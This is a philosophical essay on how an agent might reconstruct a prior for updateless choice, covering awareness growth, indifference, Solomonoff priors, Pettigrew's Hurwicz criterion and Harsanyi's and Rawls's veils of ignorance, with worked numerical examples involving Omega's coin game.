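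He then asks whether the usual arguments for conditionalization could provide a rule for awareness growth. He considers three kinds of argument, each with one version about practical gains and another about the accuracy or other epistemic value of credences. All six support conditionalization as a response to new evidence, but they disagree about new possibilities:

| Basis of the argument | What it requires when a new possibility occurs to the agent |
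|---|---|
| The agent should make the plan for changing its credences that is best by its old ones | Nothing |
| Its old and planned credences together shouldn't guarantee a worse result than some alternative | Its old credences must be an average of those it might move to |
| Its new credences should be the best ones by its old ones | Keep the old credences if a known possibility divides; nothing if a further one appears |

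The arguments in the first row fail because the agent can't work out how well a plan would do. It can list the evidence it might receive tomorrow, but it can't list the new possibilities that might occur to it, because once it listed them they would already have occurred to it. The requirement in the second row is too weak to rule out much. It allows someone with a credence of 1/2 that Jan is on the left to plan, for no reason, to move to 5/12 after one new distinction occurs to her and to 7/12 after another.

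The arguments in the third row are more demanding, but Pettigrew points out that they work only while the agent still treats its old credences as authoritative. An agent may stop doing so when it becomes aware of a new possibility, typically because it realizes that it would have started with different credences if it had thought of the possibility earlier. Usually this affects only some of its credences. For example, learning of a new political position may unsettle someone's opinions about Jan but not her beliefs about the number of white rhinos. New evidence can also lead people to abandon their old credences, but Pettigrew thinks this is much rarer, because they have usually already considered that they might receive it.

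On his view, no norm determines when people should stop relying on their old credences. Two people could therefore start with the same credences about Jan, learn the same distinction, and reasonably reconstruct different priors. Suppose Omega asks for $100 because Jan turned out not to be a liberal, and would have paid $120 if she had been one. The policy of paying has an expected value of about −$27 for someone who still gives "liberal" a credence of 1/3, and $10 for someone who has moved to 1/2. Appealing to the credences they should have had doesn't determine which prior to use.

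### Can the evidence be separated out?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had earlier written about agents racing to make commitments before others do, called the idea of reconstructing a prior "fishy" in the discussion of the open-minded proposal. He thought it assumed a clean distinction between empirical evidence and "logical" or a priori evidence, so that an agent could remove the first and keep the second, and he doubted that the two are so distinct. He also thought the original problem would recur, because a prior that changes whenever the agent thinks of something new gives others a way to influence it.

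The authors agreed that nobody knows how to assign priors to logical claims, but considered this a problem for every decision theory that relies on such priors. They also defended open-mindedness because it lets an agent keep thinking of new possibilities without being stuck with a commitment based on a foolish prior. Kokotajlo found it plausible that being updateless about empirical matters helps somewhat, but the exchange didn't resolve his doubt about whether the kinds of evidence can be separated.

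The examples give some support to that doubt. Alice thought of crazy opponents because she saw one hold course, so the observation she is supposed to set aside also made her aware of the possibility she is supposed to keep. Mahtani similarly describes how the tone of the singing might make the guest think of another tenant and also raise her credence that there is one.

Suppose the guest would have given the possibility of another tenant a credence of 0.2 if asked beforehand, and the unfamiliar voice raises this to 0.6. An open-minded prior should include the possibility at 0.2. But she had never consciously considered it before she heard the voice, so 0.6 is the only credence she remembers having. She can estimate the earlier one, perhaps by asking how surprised she would have been, though the voice may be influencing her answer. Reconstruction is still possible, but it takes judgment to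 keep a possibility while removing the evidence for it, even when the two seem easy to tell apart.

### When the principles are learned

Macé and colleagues would like open-minded agents to be able to revise their principles for setting priors as well as the list of possibilities. An early prior may be foolish because it rests on no good principle, and an agent that discovers a better principle should be able to reconsider its commitments. Demski makes a case for this in defending open-minded updatelessness. Suppose people want an AI to choose updatelessly by the human prior, which they have narrowed down to two candidates. They can't tell which is correct, but the AI could find out. If it treated the two as equally likely forever, the result could be catastrophic according to the correct prior. They should therefore want the AI to learn which prior is correct and use it. Demski argues that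 people are in the same position with their own priors, since they are still working out which ones to endorse.

This makes the agent updateful about one thing, the correctness of its prior. A commenter on Demski's post objected that there is no general way to tell safe updates from unsafe ones. Someone could punish an agent for changing its mind about which beliefs to endorse, just as someone could punish it for learning how a coin landed. Demski was willing to assume that such punishment doesn't occur in the simple cases used to test a theory, provided that the theory also behaves fairly sensibly in cases where it does occur.

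A late adopter faces a further difficulty if it learned its principles from experience. Suppose Alice used to divide her credence evenly among the kinds of opponent she could think of. After watching hundreds of games, she decides that this overestimates the outlandish kinds, and she now gives each of them a tenth of the credence she gives an ordinary one. Under her new principle, a crazy opponent has a prior of 1/11. Her expected loss from holding course is then about 0.91, slightly less than from swerving, so she holds course. But the games are her only reason for preferring this principle. If she removes them along with her other observations, she must return to an even division, and she swerves.

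She can defend keeping the principle if she learned it before her present game began and wants to exclude only what has happened since. Keeping it would be much harder to defend if she had adopted it after seeing her opponent hold course, since the prior would then reflect the observation she was trying to remove. If she wants to go back to a standpoint with no evidence at all, she can keep only principles that need no evidence. Macé and colleagues mention two familiar candidates, indifference and a preference for simple or natural hypotheses. They consider such principles a useful starting point, though often too demanding to compute.

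## Priors set by indifference or simplicity

Indifference and a preference for simple hypotheses appeal to a late adopter because neither rule depends on the agent's past. An agent that has lost its old credences, or has always known that the coin landed tails, could apply them just as easily. If such a rule fixed every probability, two agents using it when facing Omega would reconstruct the same prior, and neither could adjust it to avoid paying $100. But the agent must make some choices before applying either rule, and those choices can determine whether it pays.

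### Dividing up the possibilities

Under the principle of indifference, an agent with no evidence favouring any possibility should give them all equal credence. If the possibilities are heads and tails, each gets 1/2, and the agent pays Omega even when the prize is only $120.

The result depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. Suppose an agent wonders whether it was more likely to meet Omega or No-mega, who rewards people for refusing Omega. If it counts two possibilities, No-mega gets a credence of 1/2, and refusing is the better policy. If it distinguishes three Omegas that flip coins, roll dice and draw cards, all offering equally good terms, No-mega gets 1/4, and paying is better.

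With a continuous quantity, there may be no obvious list of possibilities to count. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides between 1 and 4 centimetres, and the agent knows nothing else about them. Omega picks a cube and asks for $100 if its side is longer than 2 centimetres. If the side is 2 centimetres or less, Omega pays $300 to an agent that it predicts would have paid. The agent could spread its credence evenly over the possible side lengths, face areas or volumes:

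| Quantity over which credence is even | Range | Credence that the side is 2 cm or less | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 1 to 4 cm | 1/3 | +$33.33 |
| Face area | 1 to 16 cm² | 1/5 | −$20.00 |
| Volume | 1 to 64 cm³ | 1/9 | −$55.56 |
| Logarithm of the side | 0 to log 4 | 1/2 | +$100.00 |

In a similar puzzle published in 1889, Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints uniformly at random around the circle, 1/2 if one picks its distance from the centre that way, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint that way over the disc.

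The physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed a way to choose between such answers. The agent looks for ways to redescribe the problem that leave its information unchanged, and requires its credences to stay the same under all of them. The last row of the table meets this requirement for a cube's side, face area and volume. The logarithm of the face area is twice that of the side, and the logarithm of the volume is three times that of the side, so spreading credence evenly over one logarithm also spreads it evenly over the other two.

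This method works when the agent knows which redescriptions make no difference, but that requires a judgment about the problem. The method can also fail to give a usable prior. If the factory could make cubes of any size down to zero, the logarithms of their sizes would have no lower limit, and no probability distribution is uniform over an infinite range.

### Weighting hypotheses by their length

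Ray Solomonoff's proposal from the 1960s replaces the list of possibilities with computer programs. It uses a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can imitate any other when given the right program. The agent encodes what it might observe as strings of 0s and 1s. The prior weight of a string x on a machine U is

λ_U(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum runs over the programs p that make U print something beginning with x, leaving out any program that merely adds unnecessary bits to a shorter one. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024 and an 11-bit program half as much. The shortest programs therefore contribute most of the weight. The length of the shortest program that prints a string is its Kolmogorov complexity.

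With this formula, the agent is indifferent between the machine's possible inputs, and the machine determines which outputs they lead to. λ_U(x) is the chance that the output would begin with x if the input bits came from flipping a fair coin. Some inputs never produce enough output, so the weights can add up to less than 1, and the agent has to rescale them to get probabilities.

Whether this prior deserves to be called universal is controversial. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, contrasts it with what he calls the Bayesian establishment view, which holds that an inductive inference is justified only relative to a prior and that no prior is universal. Solomonoff's advocates hope for a rigorous solution to the problem of induction, the problem of justifying predictions from past experience.

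No agent can compute the prior exactly, because it would need to know what every program eventually prints, and no general method can determine whether a program that has printed nothing so far ever will. An agent can approximate the prior by running more programs for longer and adding to the weights as they print, but it can't tell how close the approximation is. Suppose it has found a 10-bit program that prints heads and a 12-bit program that prints tails, which gives heads a credence of 0.8. If a 9-bit program that has been running for years then prints tails, the credence in heads drops to 4/13, or about 0.31, which is low enough to reverse the choice when the prize is $120.

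### Why the invariance theorem does not help

Solomonoff's prior also depends on the machine, or, equivalently, on the language in which the agent writes its descriptions. Its defenders reply with the invariance theorem. Since a universal machine U can imitate any machine T, there is some string q that makes U treat whatever follows as a program for T. Every program for T then works on U at the cost of q's extra bits. As *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) puts it, Solomonoff priors differ only by a multiplicative constant:

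λ_U(x) ≥ 2^(−length of q) × λ_T(x)

The same holds in the other direction with a different translating string. So the weights that two languages assign to a string differ by at most a fixed factor, however long the string is.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain that when an agent uses the universal prior to predict a sequence generated by a program, its number of mistakes is at most a multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. Changing the machine that defines the prior changes this limit only by a constant, so an agent with a badly chosen machine makes some extra mistakes early on and then predicts as well as any other agent.

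An agent that chooses a policy only once makes no later predictions that could average out a bad start. Suppose one language describes heads in 10 bits and tails in 12, and another reverses the lengths. Ignoring longer programs, the first language gives heads a weight of 1/1,024 and tails 1/4,096, a ratio of four to one in favor of heads. The second gives the same ratio in favor of tails.

| Language | Heads | Tails | Credence in heads | Value of paying, $120 prize | Value of paying, $10,000 prize |
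|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 bits | 12 bits | 0.8 | +$76 | +$7,980 |
| Second | 12 bits | 10 bits | 0.2 | −$56 | +$1,920 |

With the $120 prize, an agent that uses the first language pays and an agent that uses the second refuses. Each outcome's weight differs between the languages by a factor of only four, which a two-bit translating string would allow. Both agents pay when the prize is $10,000, but a language in which heads takes 7 bits more than tails gives heads a credence of 1/129, and paying then has an expected loss of about $22. Translating between two ordinary programming languages takes far more than 7 bits.

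*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) accepts that the choice of machine matters for short sequences, because for any short sequence and any continuation, some machine predicts that continuation. It proposes putting prior knowledge, up to everything science has discovered, in front of the sequence so that the machine always works with a long string. A late adopter can use this remedy only for knowledge it decides to keep.

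Suppose that in one language, the hypothesis that a coin favours tails three to one is 20 bits shorter than the hypothesis that it is fair. Before any evidence, the odds against a fair coin are about a million to one. If the agent keeps a record of 98 earlier flips of the coin, half of them heads, the odds move slightly in favour of a fair coin, and further balanced flips would soon make the choice of language unimportant. But if the agent removes the record along with the result of Omega's flip, the odds return to a million to one against a fair coin. Keeping earlier evidence also doesn't help with questions on which the agent never had much evidence, such as how common No-megas are.

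### Looking for the right language

*The Relativity of Induction* (2020) argues that there is no language that every agent ought to use. Any describable way of matching strings to hypotheses is a valid language, so for any finite set of hypotheses, the choice of language entirely determines their relative prior probabilities. Picking the simplest language doesn't help, because every language comes out as the simplest when it is the one used to measure simplicity.

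Leike and Hutter report a more ambitious attempt by Markus Müller. He considered how easily universal machines imitate each other and looked for a stable distribution over them, which would have favoured machines that are easy for others to imitate, but no such distribution exists. One could also require a machine to be easy to imitate on some reference machine, but that requires choosing the reference machine.

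An agent that averages over languages still has to choose the weights. If it gives the first language in the table a weight of w and the second a weight of 1 − w, its credence in heads is 0.2 + 0.6 × w, so with the $120 prize it should pay only if w is above about 0.42. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies a general version of this idea, with a prior over machines as well as over programs. As long as the prior over machines includes all the universal ones, the resulting priors over data are equivalent to the ones available from ordinary Solomonoff induction, so the extra level doesn't narrow the agent's options.

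The effect on policies can be much larger than in the coin case. Leike and Hutter studied AIXI, an idealized agent that uses a universal prior over environments and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Invariance theorems hold for complexity and for prediction, but the two authors show that AIXI can have none. They construct what they call a dogmatic prior in three steps:

1. Take any policy that a computer could carry out, however foolish.
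2. Describe an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives it zero reward forever once it deviates.
3. Choose a machine on which this environment has a very short program, so that it gets most of the prior weight.

AIXI then follows the policy as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so. Experience can't correct it, because an agent that never deviates can't tell the punishing environment from a normal one. If the tiny reward is a thousandth of the maximum, the rigged machine needs only 10 extra bits to imitate the original one. For an agent that cares only about a finite number of steps, every policy has some universal prior that makes it the only optimal one.

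Leike and Hutter regard such machines as unnatural, and few people would choose one by accident. Their result still matters to a late adopter because it concerns the value of whole policies judged from the beginning, which is what a reconstructed prior is used to assess. It also doesn't require a predictor, since the agent's prior opinion about what would happen if it acted differently is enough.

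### The probability of being this observer

A prior over worlds doesn't specify which observer the agent is. Two people in the same world see different things, so a program that prints one person's observations must both describe the world and pick out that person. A universal prior over the agent's own observations therefore also assigns a probability to being each observer. Wei Dai suggested such an approach in the late 1990s but has since rejected it.

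Suppose the copy of an agent in room 1 can give up $100 so that the copy in room 2 gets $10,000. If the agent gives itself an even chance of being either copy, paying has an expected value of $4,950. Suppose instead that the shortest programs find a copy by the binary number on its door, and each extra digit halves the weight. Room 1 takes one digit and room 2 takes two, so the credences are 2/3 and 1/3, and the expected value falls to about $3,267. If Omega renumbers the second room 1,000,000, which takes 20 binary digits, the expected value is about −$99.98.

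It is hard to see why the number on a door should matter this much, since the two copies are equally real and there is one in each room every time Omega plays the game. A defender could answer that the shortest program probably wouldn't use door numbers. But nobody knows what it would use instead, and that might be just as arbitrary, such as a copy's position or size. An agent that guesses at the shortest program is likely to arrive at the answer it already expected.

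One advantage of unequal weights is that they can cover infinitely many copies. The copies can't all have the same positive probability, but weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1. Treating the weights as measures of how much the agent cares about each copy avoids the claim that an agent is more likely to be the copy with the shorter address, but the agent would then care less about someone because their location takes longer to describe.

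### Choosing a prior by a rule for total ignorance

Pettigrew takes a different approach in *Taking risks and picking priors* (2020), treating the choice of credences as a decision in which accuracy is the utility. The agent has no probabilities yet, so it can't maximize expected accuracy and needs a rule for decisions under total ignorance. He points out that this situation can arise not only for an imaginary being with no evidence but also for a scientist who has opinions and may be unable to use them as the priors for a published model. A late adopter is in much the same position, since it has credences but can't use them as its prior.

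Pettigrew's rule, the Generalized Hurwicz Criterion, extends one by the economist Leonid Hurwicz. The agent ranks an option's possible payoffs from best to worst, multiplies each by a weight for its rank, and adds up the results. It then chooses the option with the highest total. According to a review of Pettigrew's book *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the weights can vary with the agent's appetite for risk. The most risk-seeking agent puts all the weight on the best case, and the most risk-averse puts it all on the worst.

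Suppose the penalty for inaccurate credences about a coin toss is found by squaring each credence's distance from the truth and adding the results for heads and tails. A credence of 0.5 in heads then receives a penalty of 0.5 however the coin lands. A credence of 0.6 receives a penalty of 0.32 if the coin lands heads and 0.72 if it lands tails.

| Weight on the best case | Weight on the worst case | Cost of 0.5 in heads | Cost of 0.6 in heads | Best credence in heads |
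|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.6 or 0.4 |

A cautious agent splits its credence evenly between the possible states of the world because this protects it against being badly wrong. The principle of indifference recommends the same credences but lacks this reason for them. Pettigrew shows that quite a wide range of attitudes to risk leads to an even split. But the agent has to list the possible states first. If it counts two ways for a coin to land tails and one way to land heads, an even split gives heads a credence of 1/3.

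The agent in the last row may choose either 0.6 or 0.4, because the criterion depends only on how good each case is, not on which world it occurs in. With the $120 prize, the agent should pay at 0.6 and refuse at 0.4, so it may do either even after settling its attitude to risk. Pettigrew also shows that for every coherent prior there are weights that permit it. Requiring every weight to be positive excludes only priors that assign probability 1 to something that might be false.

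In *Taking risks and picking posteriors*, Pettigrew considers judging a prior together with a plan for updating it. The permitted priors then depend on what the agent might learn. In one case with four possible worlds, no prior permitted for one set of possible evidence is permitted for another. An agent at the start of its life doesn't know what evidence it will get, so Pettigrew recommends judging the prior on its own and then conditionalizing. An agent that chooses a prior after learning does know what evidence it got, and this could affect its choice if it judged priors together with updating plans.

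In *An alternative model of permissivism about epistemic risk*, Schwarz objects that rational priors must favour some possibilities over others. Without unusual evidence, an agent should expect observed patterns to continue and witnesses to tell the truth. But an agent who starts with equal credence in every possible sequence of sunny and rainy days will still have a credence of 1/2 in rain tomorrow after a hundred sunny days. Schwarz thinks the right norms require a low credence in sceptical possibilities, where patterns break or witnesses lie, but probably don't fix exactly how low. This would rule out a late adopter treating Omega as equally likely to be honest or lying, but late adopters with different permitted priors could still disagree about a $120 prize.

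### Whether there is a correct prior

The freedom these rules leave would matter less if one of the permitted priors were correct. An imaginary critic in Demski's essay on open-minded updatelessness claims that priors are subjective and that an agent has to trust its own. One commenter wasn't sure, and thought that working out what our priors should be is part of philosophy. On this view, Demski's example of an agent that refuses Omega because of imaginary lizards shows only that the agent has a bad prior. An ordinary Bayesian could also avoid apples all its life because its prior gave too much weight to a god who rewards people for doing so after death. Demski replied that an updateless agent faces both problems and that the lizards are harder to deal with.

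Another commenter suggested that strange hypotheses might cancel out, since for every world that rewards refusing Omega there could be one that rewards paying. Demski admitted that he had overstated the danger but doubted that everything would cancel. Under a simplicity prior, opposite hypotheses cancel only if their descriptions are equally long. Suppose the lizard world has weight 2^(−30), and its mirror image, which takes two more bits to describe, has weight 2^(−32). If the agent gives nearly all its remaining credence to Omega's usual game, a reward of more than about $7 trillion would still make it refuse.

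Demski takes a position between the two sides. Calling a prior subjective doesn't help someone decide which prior to use, because asking that question already assumes that some priors are better than others. He compares his view to a form of moral realism on which the standards are ours but we can still be mistaken about what they require. For coins, he suggests that one can regard a flip as fair if it belongs naturally to a series in which about half the flips land heads and which has no other exploitable pattern. This standard would settle the coin case, but it depends on what the agent knows about other coins, and it doesn't apply to a predictor that nobody has met before.

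### How much freedom each rule leaves

| Rule | What the agent still has to choose | Credences in heads it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | How to divide the possibilities | Any fraction between 0 and 1, if it divides heads and tails finely enough |
| Universal prior | A machine or language | As close as it likes to any number between 0 and 1 |
| Generalized Hurwicz Criterion | The possible worlds, the weights, and which world gets which credence | Any number between 0 and 1 |

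If the Hurwicz weights are all positive, none of the three rules allows a credence of exactly 0 in heads, so a late adopter that follows one of them can't refuse Omega on the grounds that tails was certain all along. But each rule can produce a credence in heads low enough for the adopter to refuse even when the prize is $10,000.

The rules leave much less choice of prior once the agent has fixed a division of the possibilities, a language or a set of weights. Most people would divide a coin's possibilities into heads and tails without thinking, and most programmers would measure simplicity in a familiar programming language. These are sensible conventions, and agents that share them will often agree. But an agent finds a division or a language natural because of what it has learned and the problems it has had to solve, so a prior based on either again depends on the agent's history.

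## The veil of ignorance as a prior over positions

A late adopter could also set its prior from behind a veil of ignorance, giving itself an equal chance of having been in each person's position. The economist John Harsanyi proposed this in the 1950s as an account of moral judgment. His rule resembles the principle of indifference, applied to people instead of possible worlds. But it also requires the chooser to adopt other people's tastes, which is more than a prior can do.

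### Harsanyi's impartial observer

Harsanyi proposed comparing social systems as if one were equally likely to occupy any social position in each. He first presented the idea in only a few lines of *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953), as Mongin and Pivato (2018) note in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, and extended it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). In a later restatement, *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), he imagines a millionaire who prefers capitalism because socialism would probably make him a badly paid minor official. Harsanyi says this preference may be reasonable, but nobody would call it a moral judgment. It would become one if the millionaire compared the two systems assuming he had an equal chance of each position.

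Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, set out the argument's assumptions:

1. One prospect is at least as good as another if and only if a rational and sympathetic observer, with an equal chance of taking anyone's place, would like it at least as much.
2. A rational observer's preferences obey expected utility theory.
3. A sympathetic observer who had to take someone's place, with that person's tastes and other traits, would rank prospects according to how good they are for that person.

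They call the last assumption the Principle of Acceptance. The 1953 paper contains nothing like it, and Harsanyi first mentioned it briefly in a 1955 footnote.

If there are n people with utilities U₁ to Uₙ, the observer has a 1/n chance of getting each of these utilities. The expected utility is therefore

(1/n) × (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ)

This is the average utility, so the observer prefers whatever makes the average highest.

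Suppose Ann and Ben compete for some land and Ann wins, which leaves her with a utility of 100 and Ben with 0. She can give him part of the land, which would lower her utility by 40 and raise his by 60. For an observer with an equal chance of being either of them, giving raises expected utility from 50 to 60, a gain of 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 10.

### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's 1955 paper contains another argument for adding up utilities, his aggregation theorem, which doesn't require anyone to imagine being someone else. The theorem assumes that each person's ranking of uncertain prospects obeys expected utility theory, and that the moral ranking does too. It also assumes the ex ante Pareto principle, under which a prospect that is at least as good for everyone, and better for someone, is better overall. These assumptions imply that the moral value of a prospect is a weighted sum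 of the utilities it gives to individuals.

The theorem does not determine the weights. If Ann's weight is 1 and Ben's is b, giving is worth 60 × b − 40, which is positive only if b is above 2/3. Equal weights require a further assumption about impartiality. A passage from the 1955 paper, quoted in *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, derives them from an impartial observer who has an equal probability of being put in anyone's place, so the observer's prospects are worth the average utility.

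The ex ante Pareto principle can support sharing without a veil if Ann and Ben choose before the contest. Suppose each has an even chance of winning, and they compare a policy under which the winner shares with one under which nobody does. Each expects to gain 10 from the sharing policy, so the principle favours it. After Ann has won, sharing is worse for her and better for Ben, so the principle no longer favours either option.

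Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that some philosophers reject the principle even before the contest, because they accept it for outcomes that are certain but not for uncertain prospects. In this case everyone can foresee that the policy will leave somebody 40 worse off, although nobody yet knows who.

### Rawls's veil without probabilities

John Rawls made the veil of ignorance famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls conceives of the moral standpoint as a general agreement among the members of a society, rather than the view of a single observer. The veil hides their personal characteristics and conceptions of the good from them.

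Gustafsson and Kowalczyk identify three main ways Rawls's veil of ignorance differs from Harsanyi's. Rawls's choosers consider the positions of representatives of social classes rather than of individuals. They may not use probabilities, and they follow the maximin rule, which ranks options by their worst result.

Rawls meant his theory for the basic institutions of a society, but the sharing example shows how the maximin rule works. If Ann gives, the worse-off position improves from 0 to 60, so maximin favours giving. It would still favour giving if Ben gained only 1 and Ann lost 40, although average utility would then fall by 19.5.

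Harsanyi thought that he and Rawls had started from almost identical assumptions, and that Rawls had then made a technical mistake by using maximin, a highly irrational decision rule. Rawls's refusal to use probabilities is easier to defend than maximin. Someone behind the veil has no evidence that she is equally likely to be Ann or Ben, and the principle of indifference is a weak basis for assuming it. Harsanyi can answer that the equal chances express a requirement to be impartial and aren't an estimate. This is a good answer, but it means that these probabilities aren't ordinary credences.

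Philosophers still dispute the equal-chance assumption. Lara Buchak has used a version of it to defend a form of utilitarianism that she says escapes Rawls's objection that utilitarians blur the distinction between persons. Weithman argues in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* that her assumption is untenable.

Rawls's veil can't supply a late adopter with a prior, because it contains no probabilities. The agent could apply maximin directly to its own policies, but then it would refuse to pay Omega, since paying is the only policy that can lose money.

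### What counts as a position

Harsanyi numbers the positions so that each person has exactly one. Defining positions differently can change the result. Suppose Ann now runs three farms and Ben runs one. An observer equally likely to run any of the four farms has a 3/4 chance of being in Ann's place.

| What the observer counts | Chance of the winner's place | Value of giving |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1/2 | +10 |
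| Farms | 3/4 | −15 |

Giving is the better policy only if the chance of being the winner is below 0.6.

Harsanyi has a strong reply. Someone who wants to be impartial between Ann and Ben shouldn't count Ann three times just because she owns three farms. The same reasoning rules out a simplicity prior over observers, which would give people unequal weights because some take longer to describe. The aim of treating people equally therefore singles out one way of dividing up the possibilities, which the principle of indifference couldn't do by itself.

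But the reply works only for an agent with this aim. If Ann wants to know how likely she was to win, she can't work it out from the number of people in the contest. She might have been the stronger competitor, with a 3/4 chance of winning. The right value for a policy of giving would then be −15, even if giving would have brought her 60 after a defeat. Her actual odds may be open to dispute.

Counting people is also harder when the choice affects how many there will be. Suppose two people each have a utility of 5, and a policy would add a third with a utility of 3 without affecting the others. The average would fall from 5 to about 4.33, so an observer who is certain to be one of the people who exist prefers not to add anyone. If the observer instead has an equal chance of each of three places under both options, and gets 0 in an unfilled place, adding the third person raises expected utility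 from about 3.33 to 4.33. This second method gives the same ranking as total utility. Harsanyi thought that the average gives far better results for population policy, but assuming an equal chance of each position leaves open whether an unfilled place counts as a position.

### The agent's own situations and other people's lives

A late adopter could take from Harsanyi either a set of probabilities over situations it might itself have been in, or impartiality between persons. Using the probabilities would leave its goals unchanged, but adopting impartiality would replace them with everyone's goals.

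To see the difference, suppose Ann and Ben had equal chances of winning the contest, and Ann won. Ann wants only trees and Ben wants only statues, and each tree or statue is worth one unit of utility to the person who wants it. The land Ann could give away has room for 40 of her trees or 60 of Ben's statues. If Ben had won and shared, Ann would have received enough land for 60 trees.

| What Ann treats as uncertain | Whose goals she uses | Value of giving |
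|---|---|---|
| Who won, if Ben would have shared only with someone who would share with him | Her own | +10 |
| Who won, if her policy would have made no difference to Ben | Her own | −20 |
| Which of the two people she is | Her own | −40 |
| Which of the two people she is | Those of the person whose place she takes | +10 |

The first row has the same structure as Omega's game because Ben's behaviour would have depended on Ann's policy. In the second row, Ben would have acted the same way whatever her policy, so she can only lose by giving.

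The last row, Harsanyi's, doesn't depend on what Ben would have done if he had won. The observer knows that Ann won and considers only the transfer she can make now, in which one person loses 40 and the other gains 60. In the third row, Ann imagines that she might be Ben but still cares only about trees. Giving destroys room for 40 trees whoever she turns out to be, so uncertainty about who she is leads her to maximize average utility only if she also adopts Ben's goals when she imagines being him.

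Ann may once have had a credence of 1/2 that she would win, and she can try to recover it, but she was never uncertain whether she was Ben. Harsanyi calls the equal chance of being either person a "fictitious assumption" and says the person judging only has to try her best to disregard her position, even if she knows it. He adds that the same reasoning works for an interested outsider. An outsider has no chance of turning out to be Ann or Ben, so the 1/2 assigned to being each of them can't be a belief he held before he learned who he was.

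An ur-prior specifies only how likely each position is, so it can't give Ann a reason to value statues. This is true even though an ur-prior goes back further than any belief Ann actually held, and with no evidence at all she might be uncertain even about her identity. Copies of an agent made by Omega are in a similar situation before they read the numbers on their doors.

Harsanyi distinguishes a person's personal preferences, which usually give more weight to herself, her family and her friends, from her moral preferences, which may or may not have much influence on what she does. An agent that starts acting on its moral preferences has changed what it is trying to achieve. Its reasons may be excellent, but they are moral reasons, which an argument for updateless choice doesn't provide.

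Impartiality also leads to a different choice in Omega's case. Suppose Monday's coin landed tails and Omega has no use for money. If the agent pays, it loses $100 and nobody gains, so an observer with an equal chance of being anyone in the actual world would want it to refuse. The observer would favour paying only if the positions included the agent's place in the world where the coin landed heads. To weigh that place, the observer would need a credence in heads, which is what the late adopter was trying to reconstruct.

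### Comparing one person's utility with another's

The values in the sharing example assume that a unit of Ben's utility counts as much as a unit of Ann's. Expected utility theory doesn't guarantee this, because multiplying all of Ben's utilities by the same positive number doesn't change how he ranks prospects.

The Principle of Acceptance doesn't fix the scale either. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show what is missing. Let a be a person's own utility for some outcome, on a scale from 0 for her worst outcome to 1 for her best. Let w and v be the observer's utilities for having that worst and best outcome in her place. The observer's utility for the outcome is then

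w + a × (v − w)

The person's own preferences determine a, but the observer has to supply v and w. If the observer decides that one of Ben's units matters half as much as one of Ann's, Ben's gain of 60 counts as 30, and giving is worth −5. Giving has a positive value only if one of Ben's units counts for more than 2/3 of one of Ann's.

Harsanyi thought that people can make such comparisons by empathizing with each other. His fallback was an analogy with probability. A rational person has to act as if she assigned probabilities to hypotheses, even when the evidence doesn't settle those probabilities. Similarly, he argued, a rational and impartial person has to act as if she could compare people's utilities. John Broome holds that the comparison comes from the moral judgment itself. As Nebel explains Broome's view, when we judge that a benefit to one person counts for more than a benefit to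 another, that judgment determines how the two benefits compare.

On either of these views, Ann's judgment about whether to give is part of what sets the exchange rate between her utility and Ben's, so she can't find the rate first and then use it to decide. This is a bigger problem for someone who hoped to use the veil to work out what to do than for someone who wants a consistent set of moral views.

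An agent that considers only its own possible situations can avoid the difficulty. If Ann would have wanted trees whether she won or lost, she can value both cases on a single scale. If losing would have changed her goals, she can judge both cases by her present goals, as in Meacham's averaging version of cohesive decision theory.

### Utility and well-being

Amartya Sen and John Weymark object that Harsanyi's theorems concern the wrong quantity. The theorems use John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's utilities, which represent how people rank gambles. Utilitarians want to maximize well-being, but a person's utility may not rise in proportion to her well-being.

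Suppose a person's utility is 10 times the square root of her well-being. She is then indifferent between a well-being of 25 for certain and an even chance of 100 or 0, since both have an expected utility of 50. Here is what happens in the sharing example if Ann and Ben are both like this:

| | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | Average utility | Ann's well-being | Ben's well-being | Average well-being |
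|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann keeps everything | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Ann gives | 60 | 60 | 60 | 36 | 36 | 36 |

The observer favours giving because it raises average utility by 10, even though it lowers average well-being by 14. These preferences make the observer a prioritarian, someone who gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, rather than a utilitarian.

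Harsanyi replied that Sen was describing utilitarianism while refusing to call it that. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point, but she offers a better defence of his position. She argues that before decision theory, "well-being" didn't refer to one precise quantity. People could often tell which of two lives went better for someone without there being a fact about how many times better it was. Similarly, one box can clearly be bigger than another, although "twice as big" could mean twice the side, the face area or the volume. On her view, Harsanyi was entitled to make the word precise by using preferences over gambles, and his dispute with Sen is about what the word means.

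Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, goes further and argues that the two quantities differ only in where zero is. Dietrich (2022), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, argues that natural assumptions lead to a measure of welfare that differs from utility, and that using this measure changes Harsanyi's result.

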